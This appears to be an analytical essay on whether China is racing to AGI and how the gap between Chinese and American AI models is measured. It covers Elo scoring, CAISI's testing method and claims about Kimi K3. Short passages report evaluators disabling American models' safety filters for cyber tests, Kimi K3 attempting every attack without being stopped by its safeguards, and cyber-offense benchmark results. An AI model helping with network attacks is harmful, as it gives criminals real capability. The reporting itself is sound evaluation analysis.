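Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in a chapter titled *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) began as a story but could come true if enough people believe it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In another article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

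This worry dates back to at least 2017, when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But a claim can be true whoever makes it first, so the story's American origins are not enough to determine what China is doing.

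Evidence about Chinese conduct is more useful. Rendall and colleagues point out that there is not yet the secrecy or control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and that China is not obviously behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". This caveat matters because a government with a secret programme would also say little. But such a programme would need an enormous number of chips in one place, or at least under one authority. Transformer's report of no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power is therefore better evidence against a state-led race than official silence.

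In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. The fiction, on this view, is that China is already competing for such a lasting advantage.

### What Beijing wants and what Chinese companies want

"China" in Helberg's sentence could mean the government, the companies or both. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution distinguished between them in testimony to a House committee in April. Chan (2026) says Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about trying to achieve AGI.

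Official documents mostly support Chan's reading of the government. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ plan, China's main blueprint for AI. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 does state a cautious aim of exploring ways to develop "general artificial intelligence". Even the commission's own staff now describe the policy much as Chan does. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission, calls widespread adoption the central organising principle of Chinese AI policy.

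Translation adds to the confusion. Luong explains that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers to broadly capable AI, without equating it with human intelligence. An American who reads a translated promise to develop AGI may therefore think Beijing has promised to build a machine as intelligent as a person.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective, and they count Alibaba among the firms explicitly aiming for superintelligence. These statements make it hard to argue that nobody in China is trying to build AGI, but they don't show that the state has adopted the companies' goal or that the companies can reach it.

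Transformer responds that the companies invest only a fraction of what Western laboratories do. The difference is large. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, by Chan's figures, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Luong gives 2025 estimates of at least $350 billion for four American companies and less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers, though Bank of America put Chinese spending at $98 billion.

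However, low spending is weak evidence of low ambition when a company cannot buy what it wants. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese developers, who also have much less capital. Luong leaves open whether China concentrates on adoption because it prefers to or because it has to. Watching how Chinese companies use additional chips could show which is true. If they put most of them into much larger training runs, shortage was probably holding them back, but the preference for adoption is probably real if they use them mainly to serve factories and customers.

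Whether China is racing to build AGI matters for policy, but knowing this would not tell us how good Chinese models are. Chan puts them several months or more behind the American frontier despite the shortage of chips. A country can stay that close by following the leader quickly. Steve Hsu met Chinese investors, researchers and officials in 2024 and found no interest in an AI arms race, according to a comment by the writer Gwern that Obsolete reproduced. Hsu's contacts were confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough and then make the product more cheaply. If they were right, the United States could face a strong competitor that had never tried to reach AGI first.

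Some talk of a Chinese Manhattan Project is better founded when it concerns chips. Chan uses a phrase almost identical to the commission's to describe Beijing's attempt to build a largely self-sufficient chip industry. All four types of evidence exist for this effort: published targets, state money, a network of companies led by Huawei, and Chinese-made chips that took 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. The results are uneven, though. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away. Better chips would also help China whether it wanted AGI or cheaper factory robots.

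Other writers use the Manhattan Project comparison more loosely. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) bases it on talent and steady research funding. Both could make China stronger at AI, but a government would want them for almost any scientific goal.

### Chinese leaders' concern about AI safety

In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party released a document that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called "the clearest indication we've seen" that concerns about AI safety had reached its top leaders. When President Xi Jinping met President Biden in Peru that November, Xi reportedly called for more dialogue and cooperation and described AI as a global challenge like climate change. Lovely cites both in Obsolete, but cautions that world leaders have reason to exaggerate their willingness to cooperate.

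These statements suggest that Beijing takes the dangers of AI seriously, but they don't show whether it wants AGI. A government that fears a technology might race to control it, as the United States raced to build the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one first, or it might seek an agreement to limit the technology. Concern about what AI could do also doesn't show that any Chinese laboratory is close to building AGI.

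A claim about intentions also needs a date. Lovely was writing in November 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 and well before the latest five-year plan, while Chan testified in April 2026, after both. Beijing could change its aims in a single meeting, and Rendall and colleagues fear that Washington's repeated claims that a race is under way might contribute to such a change. Acquiring the chips for a race would take much longer. A decision to race would probably show in how the government used the chips it already had. For instance, it might take them from many companies and give them to one project.

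## Measuring how far apart released models are

In spring 2026, published estimates of the gap between the best Chinese and American models included 2.7 per cent, two months, four months and eight months. They varied this much even though released models can be tested, which should leave less room for dispute than guessing from a company's plans or budget.

The percentage came from a comparison of two models in the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly statistical report. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led Dola-Seed-2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, by 2.7 per cent.

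Two of the other figures concern DeepSeek V4 Pro (V4), which DeepSeek released on 24 April. Both appear in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI wrote that V4 was about as capable as American models some two months old, judging by DeepSeek's own test results. On CAISI's tests, V4 was closer to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

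Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the four-month figure at the end of May. It is the average time by which the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January.

These figures are based on comparisons of different models on different tests. A surprising amount of the disagreement also comes from different ways of converting the scores into headline numbers.

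### Why "2.7 per cent" means very little

The Stanford comparison uses ratings from Arena, a website where a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings on an Elo scale, like the one chess players use. Only differences between ratings mean anything on such a scale. A model that is d points above another should win this share of their contests:

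win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The American model, Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and its lead of 2.7 per cent implies about 1,464 for the Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0. The difference of 39 points means that about 56 per cent of voters with a preference should pick Opus 4.6.

"Near-parity" is a fair description of that result, but the percentage is meaningless. It comes from dividing 39 by 1,464, and Arena ratings, like Celsius temperatures, are measured from an arbitrary zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the votes would be the same and the models would still be 39 points apart, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, it would grow to 8.4 per cent.

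The word "reach" in Caixin Global's headline is also misleading. According to the same article, DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400 points in February 2025 and trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 per cent, or about 6 points, which is a 51 per cent win rate for o1. The gap in votes was therefore wider in March 2026 than a year earlier.

Arena's votes also measure only which answers its users prefer, on the questions they choose to ask. Both models can answer many everyday requests well, and votes on those may depend on style. Two models can have nearly equal Arena scores and still differ widely in how well they handle difficult programming.

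### How CAISI tested V4

CAISI adapted its method from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate how able students are and how hard the questions are, both from the same set of answers. CAISI treats AI models as the students. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, δ. The model answers correctly with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has an even chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73 per cent if its ability is one unit higher, and to 88 per cent if it is two units higher. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, finding the abilities and difficulties that best explained which models solved which questions. Statisticians call the formula a one-parameter model because it distinguishes questions only by difficulty. CAISI chose it because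 it was simple and predicted results well.

Estimating difficulty makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, since 60 per cent on a hard test can reflect more ability than 80 per cent on an easy one. CAISI then converted the ability estimates (θ) to an Elo scale, where one unit of θ is about 174 points.

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. It committed to the set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop any whose results it disliked.

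Two of the nine tests were held out, meaning that developers had not seen the questions and so could not have trained a model on them. CAISI wrote one, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a working program in a different programming language. The other, the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2, was a set of abstract puzzles. The foundation calls it "semi-private" because a few outside organisations may have seen the puzzles.

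| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber security) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held-out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| FrontierScience (natural sciences) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (natural sciences) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
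| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| **Overall Elo score** | **1,260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **749 ± 46** | **800 ± 28** |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and it tied with GPT-5.5 on one of the mathematics tests, PUMaC. Someone choosing a model for school competition mathematics could reasonably say that China had caught up. But V4 was far behind both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on cyber security, abstract reasoning and PortBench. Its cyber security score is less certain than the others, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest.

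Overall, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4. Since 10^(460/400) is about 14, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given question were about 14 times V4's. Given the margins of error, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

Such a gap looks larger or smaller depending on how hard the question is. If V4 has a 10 per cent chance of answering correctly, GPT-5.5 should have about a 61 per cent chance, but if V4 has a 90 per cent chance, GPT-5.5 should have 99 per cent. Easy tests therefore make rival models look alike, and the mathematics tests had become easy for all four of these models.

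In the table, GPT-5.5's odds on whole tests are far less than 14 times V4's. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent and V4 scored 46 per cent, an odds ratio of about four and a half. The ratio is lower on whole tests because every test mixes easy and hard questions. If a test had two questions, V4 might solve one 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent of the time, for an average of 50 per cent. With odds 14 times V4's on each question, GPT-5.5 would average about 80 per cent, and the odds ratio for the whole test would be only four.

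The same issue affects percentages that avoid Stanford's problem with the zero. ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. If such a percentage compares shares of questions solved, it will tend to shrink as both countries' models approach full marks, even if the gap in their abilities stays the same.

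CAISI's gap of 460 points and Stanford's of 39 can't be compared directly. A 400-point lead means tenfold odds on both scales, but Stanford's scale measures the odds of winning a vote and CAISI's measures the odds of solving a problem. A single score also hides V4's unevenness. CAISI's formula assumes that a stronger model is stronger by the same amount on every question. That assumption plainly doesn't fit V4 and Opus 4.6, since V4 trailed Opus by 199 points overall but beat it on four of nine tests.

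### From points to months

Most people care more about time than points, so analysts convert scores into a lag. This is usually the time since the leading country first had a model as good as the trailing country's.

A model's lag behind the frontier is measured from the first American model to reach the same score. V4 scored 149.24 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, according to scores that Epoch AI collected in September. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, matched it to within a rounding error. The small GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, scored 149.33. Someone could therefore truthfully write that V4 was level with an American model released eight and a half months, five months or five weeks before it. Only the eight-and-a-half-month gap is a lag behind the frontier, because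 the other two American models were behind it themselves.

Even with the right models, the scores rarely match exactly. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to deal with this, and Epoch AI's scores show what each would mean for V4:

- **Count from the last frontier model that the rival has matched.** For V4 this was OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, which makes the lag ten and a half months. This method tends to overstate the lag, since V4 was somewhat better than o3-pro.
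- **Count from the next frontier model up.** This was GPT-5, which makes the lag eight and a half months. This method tends to understate the lag, because V4 had not quite reached GPT-5.
- **Fit a smooth line through the frontier models.** Epoch AI's line passed V4's score in the middle of July 2025, a little over nine months before V4 came out.

The pseudonymous scaling01 prefers to fit a line for each country, because fitted lines are less sensitive to when a company happens to release a model. But a fitted line hides sudden changes of pace.

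The lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. A gap of eight points equals a lag of about 16 months at the slower rate and about seven at the faster one. If a rival stays seven months behind while the leader speeds up, the gap in ability grows.

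When the leading country's models improve slowly, a rival can be many months behind but only slightly worse. In a separate analysis of the two countries, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The lag peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. American models had improved little for much of that time, and the best one in February 2024 scored less than half a point more than GPT-4.

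Epoch AI's four-month figure for open-weight models needs more explanation, because the same analysis gives the average gap as eight points, which should be about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

The difference comes from Epoch AI's rule for deciding when a model has caught up. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its analysts took the best open-weight model available and looked for the newest frontier model that was not significantly better. They tested this by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, so a model that lost 94 times out of 100 would pass. When the analysts required the open-weight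 model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Epoch AI explains all this beneath its chart, and the rule sensibly avoids treating small differences as real. But it resolves every uncertain comparison in the rival's favor. With fewer test results for each model, the scores would be less certain, more American models would count as "not significantly better", and the lag would get shorter even if no model had improved. Six or seven months is a better single estimate from the same data. Epoch AI's October 2025 version has a similar mismatch, with a lag of three months and a gap of about seven points.

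The four-month figure also compares open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar results because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American ones are closed.

A lag can also be measured forwards, as the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. This is often what matters for policy, because it is how long the lead will last, but it is a forecast. In July, scaling01 put the backward-looking lag for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at about five months, and estimated that Chinese models would take 11 months from April 2026 to match what was then Anthropic's strongest model. A politician who says that America is "six months ahead" could mean either kind of lag.

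### Objections to CAISI's figure

CAISI, a US government agency, estimated that China was eight months behind, the largest gap among the four spring figures. One commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a thread titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, offered two readings of the estimate. The charitable one was that DeepSeek had tuned V4 to do well on public tests and that the model was weaker on unfamiliar tasks. The other was that the US government had reported American models doing best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run".

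Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI about its contents and scoring. CAISI has a good reason to keep it secret, since published tests soon end up in training data. But this objection applies fully to only one of the nine tests. The ARC Prize Foundation controls the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and CAISI built its cyber security test from challenges on a public website run by Arizona State University. V4 did as badly on the cyber security test as on the two held-out tests.

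The best reply is that Epoch AI got nearly the same result with its own index. CAISI found V4 similar to GPT-5, and Epoch AI scored V4 less than one point below GPT-5. If PortBench were badly unfair to V4, CAISI should have rated it clearly lower than Epoch AI did.

When a model scores lower on a secret test than on a public one, people may also wrongly accuse its developer of cheating by training it on the public questions. DeepSeek's V4 fell from 74 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, to 44 per cent on PortBench, a secret one. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell by a similar amount, from 73 to 41, because PortBench is much harder for models of this strength. Epoch AI does think that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed ones, plausibly because their developers push harder for high scores on the public ones, but V4's two scores are no evidence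 that DeepSeek did so.

The choice of tests is a more serious problem for CAISI. Committing to a list in advance prevents an agency from picking tests after seeing the results, but the list can still favour one side. Under CAISI's weighting, the only test of cyber security and the only test of abstract reasoning each count as much as the three mathematics tests combined. If CAISI applied its rule to just the nine tests that V4 took, the three on which V4 did worst made up half of the total, compared with a third if every test had counted equally.

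No weighting is neutral, though, and DeepSeek had more freedom than CAISI to choose tests that suited it. The same thing happened in June with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its developer placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, which would have put it within weeks of the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A checker can see whether a conclusion still holds on a different set of tests. V4's results on different tests supported the claim that it was about as good as GPT-5, but not the claim that it was level with the frontier.

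CAISI is an American agency, so its results call for care, but any bias could run in either direction. A Commerce Department agency might want American products to look superior, or it might want China to look close behind, which would help to justify export controls. CAISI has published results that were awkward for American companies. In December 2025 it reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had beaten GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1 per cent to 91.8. Its V4 report also found the Chinese model cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five tests out of seven. An agency loses little by publishing such details, so they are only weak evidence of fairness.

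Agreement from other testers is stronger evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own 70 short cyber security tasks and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI had also matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to Opus 4.6. AISI put V4 level with Opus 4.5 on these tasks, a lag of five months, which suggests that cyber security was not V4's weakest area after all. However, Britain is an American ally and Epoch AI is an American organisation, so a matching result from a Chinese laboratory or a neutral country would be stronger evidence than either of theirs.

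Testers can also underrate an unfamiliar model by accident if they fail to get its best performance. Researchers call the effort to get that performance "elicitation", which includes choosing the right settings, instructions and tools. The Hacker News commenter pointed out that even an impartial tester will bias the results by overlooking more set-up faults for some models than for others. An American engineer who uses American models every day would probably notice odd behaviour in one of them sooner than in a foreign one.

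As a precaution, CAISI ran V4 on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores and used Z.ai's own instructions for the mathematics tests. Without those instructions, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, which suggests how much elicitation can affect results.

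These checks are less reassuring about the tests on which V4 did badly. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, whereas PortBench and the cyber security test require a model to work through many steps with software tools. CAISI gave every model the same basic tools and the same limit on how much text it could read and write. This is fair in one sense, but could handicap a model that was trained with different tools or needs more text to reach an answer. CAISI acknowledges that its set-up tends to produce lower scores on SWE-Bench Verified than other testers get, including for American models.

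Elicitation would have to be very poor to explain the whole gap. Z.ai's instructions improved mathematics scores by at most 10 per cent, and the same improvement on PortBench would raise V4 from 44 to about 48, still 12 points below Opus 4.6. Better-suited tools might raise it more. DeepSeek could show that poor elicitation lowered V4's scores by publishing a set-up that scores much higher on the public cyber security challenges.

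The testing in the July report also differed in a way that favours the American models. CAISI switched off some of these models' safety filters so that they would not refuse cyber security tasks. This is the right choice for comparing what each country's developers can build, but it overstates what an ordinary customer could get from the American models, which are sold with the filters on.

### Estimates from the second half of 2026

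The lag appears to have shortened over the summer. In its July report, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, which implies an overall lag of about six months. That is two months less than for V4, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the July tests covered four domains and left out abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly. AISI used the same tasks for both models and found a lag of five months for V4 and four for GLM-5.2. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's overall range for recent open-weight models as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

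In Epoch AI's September scores, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, fell between American models released in February and March 2026. It was about four and a half to five and a half months behind when it came out in July. The lag keeps growing until a better Chinese model is released. No Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had overtaken Kimi K3 by 1 September, so the lag had reached six to seven months. Two people could quote figures two months apart that autumn because one counted from the day of release and the other from the day of writing.

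Later headlines again mixed units, as they had in the spring. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to "around 3 percent", the lowest on record. A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

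The most recent figure is also the largest. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might slip to "up to nine months" behind, and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). This is a forecast with nine months as its upper limit, so shortening it to "China is nine months behind" would misreport it as a measurement of the current gap.

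## Judging claims made in the days after a release

People start making claims about a new AI model within hours of its release, but thorough independent tests can take a month or more. For example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a week commentators had put it anywhere from level with the best American models to about half a year behind them. Later tests make it possible to see who was closest.

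### The first two days

Moonshot AI's own claim was fairly modest. Its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says the model "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The company published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30. Some of Fable 5's scores may be too low, because Opus 4.8 took over when Fable 5 refused a request.

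The blogger also noted that Moonshot had included no tests of cyber security, biology or chemistry, and hardly any of advanced mathematics. Of the 35 tests, 24 covered images or work with software tools. A missing test limits what anyone can say about a model's overall ability, though it doesn't prove that the model is weak. K3 later did badly at both cyber security and advanced mathematics.

The other early evidence came from Arena's voters. K3 led their front-end coding ranking with 1,679 points, ahead of Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. No Chinese model had led that ranking before. On the Elo scale, a 48-point lead means about 57 per cent of voters with a preference should choose K3 over Fable 5. K3 ranked considerably lower in Arena's overall text ranking, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot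 is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* points out.

Axios' first report, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), sensibly warned that K3 had been available for only hours, that outsiders could not inspect its weights until 27 July, and that early benchmarks might overstate how well it did real work. A day later, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*, which opened by declaring that America's commanding lead was "gone", although the evidence had barely changed. Both articles relied mainly on Arena's rankings for front-end coding and text.

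The second article's claim that K3 had caught up with models that "defined the U.S. frontier just weeks ago" was more defensible, since it could be true even if newer American models were still ahead. The reporters contrasted K3 with DeepSeek V4, which CAISI had put eight months behind, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But CAISI based its figure on a much wider range of tests, so Arena's votes could not show how much that gap had changed.

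Moonshot tested several models on improving GPU kernels, the small programs that control how efficiently an AI chip does its calculations. It wrote that on this test K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune wrongly presented both phrases as Moonshot's verdict on the whole model in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), and repeated them the next day in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026). Moonshot's overall verdict was that K3 trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

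Gordon's claims also became more confident as the first Fortune article went on. He began one passage with "If K3's performance claims hold", but three paragraphs later referred to "the revelation" that a Chinese developer had created a "Mythos-level model". Mythos 5, the restricted Anthropic model on which Fable 5 is based, is best known for its cyber abilities. Moonshot had not compared K3 with Mythos or published any cyber results.

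Shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7 per cent on Friday and those in the Japanese investor SoftBank fell 9 per cent, though chip shares had been falling before K3 appeared. Investors had seen only the same few results as everyone else, so such falls don't confirm a claim, though they can appear to.

### Estimates from the first week

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published the first broad independent score on 17 July. K3 scored 57 points on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. It came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

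Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", writing that a gap of six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". The claim got stronger as others passed it on. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* dropped "something approaching" from its opening sentence and put "couple of weeks" in its headline.

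Describing the lag in weeks had some basis. Opus 4.8 had come out seven weeks before K3, and scaling01 used the Artificial Analysis index to calculate a lag of about a month and a half. But GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis also considered comparable to K3, was nearly three months old. Short coding problems and tool use, which were among K3's strengths, also make up 58 per cent of the index's weight.

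The blogger preferred the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Epoch AI had not yet scored K3. Converting K3's Artificial Analysis score to that index gave an estimate of 158.3. When Epoch AI's first test results came in, including poor ones in mathematics, a direct calculation gave 155.5. The frontier has recently advanced 14 points a year, so the 2.8-point correction equals more than two months of progress. The corrected score led to scaling01's final estimate of a lag of about five months.

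Other informed observers thought K3 was months behind. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess. The blogger also argued, without relying on precise scores, that K3 had to be at least three months behind because it seemed clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. This argument holds only if one counts American models that the public cannot use. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was more impressed by K3 and thought it had cut the lag to between three and five months, from between six and nine.

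Early users could not settle the question, because few of them could get the model to respond. Duncan reported in the Washington Post (*As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*) that Moonshot was so short of capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers that Sunday. Those who got through disagreed. One user told thezvi that K3 belonged in the top three, and another that it got only 70 to 90 per cent of the way to what was needed. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI and so has a stake, found it about as good at coding as the best public models of early 2026.

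### What later tests found

K3 was second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, one of the first private tests of the model. The test consists of office tasks, such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files. On 21 July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported Elo scores of 1,543 for K3 and 1,574 for Fable 5. Moonshot could not have trained K3 on these tasks, so the result is good evidence that K3's strength was not limited to public benchmarks.

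Whether K3 was cheaper than Opus 4.8 also depended on the task. Axios had reported that K3 cost 40 per cent less, but on AA-Briefcase it used so much text and so many steps that each task cost $10.57, more than with Opus 4.8. K3 took nearly an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. On the shorter tasks in the Intelligence Index, K3 was cheaper, at $0.94 a task against $1.80 for Opus 4.8.

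K3 led in front-end coding but did much worse in mathematics. The Decoder reports that it solved about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. It was also still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old, as scaling01 noted. K3 was therefore more than seven months behind in advanced mathematics.

The most detailed check of a single ability came on 23 July, when the British and American governments' testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running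 code of its own choosing. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (China, June 2026) | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
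| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The figures for running the attacker's own code matter most, because an attacker who can do this can take over the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cyber security, also failed on all 41 flaws. K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, so Fortune's description of it as "Mythos-level" was wrong about the capability that mattered most in Mythos.

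The testers called their results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they could run only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which made that estimate less certain than those for other models. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders, it did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attack.

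K3's single complete attack still matters. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. But ten attempts are too few to measure how often it would succeed, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

The practical gap may also be smaller than the gap in scores. As in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their usual safeguards, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

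These results don't show how far behind K3 was overall. Concluding from them that Chinese AI in general was far behind would repeat the mistake Axios made when it drew its conclusion largely from front-end coding. Shen (2026) avoided this by naming the ability in the headline, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

The cyber tests also bear on a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited this claim and added that K3 had appeared ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't cover cyber security, so they could not show that Amodei was wrong. The joint evaluation is more relevant to his claim, but it did not express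 the gap in months.

### Forecasts that underestimated China

Before K3 came out, some people had made the opposite error of underestimating Chinese laboratories. About a week before the release, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that they were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", a line quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. K3, built by a Chinese company with roughly 300 employees, then led the world in front-end coding and matched Fable 5 at optimising GPU kernels.

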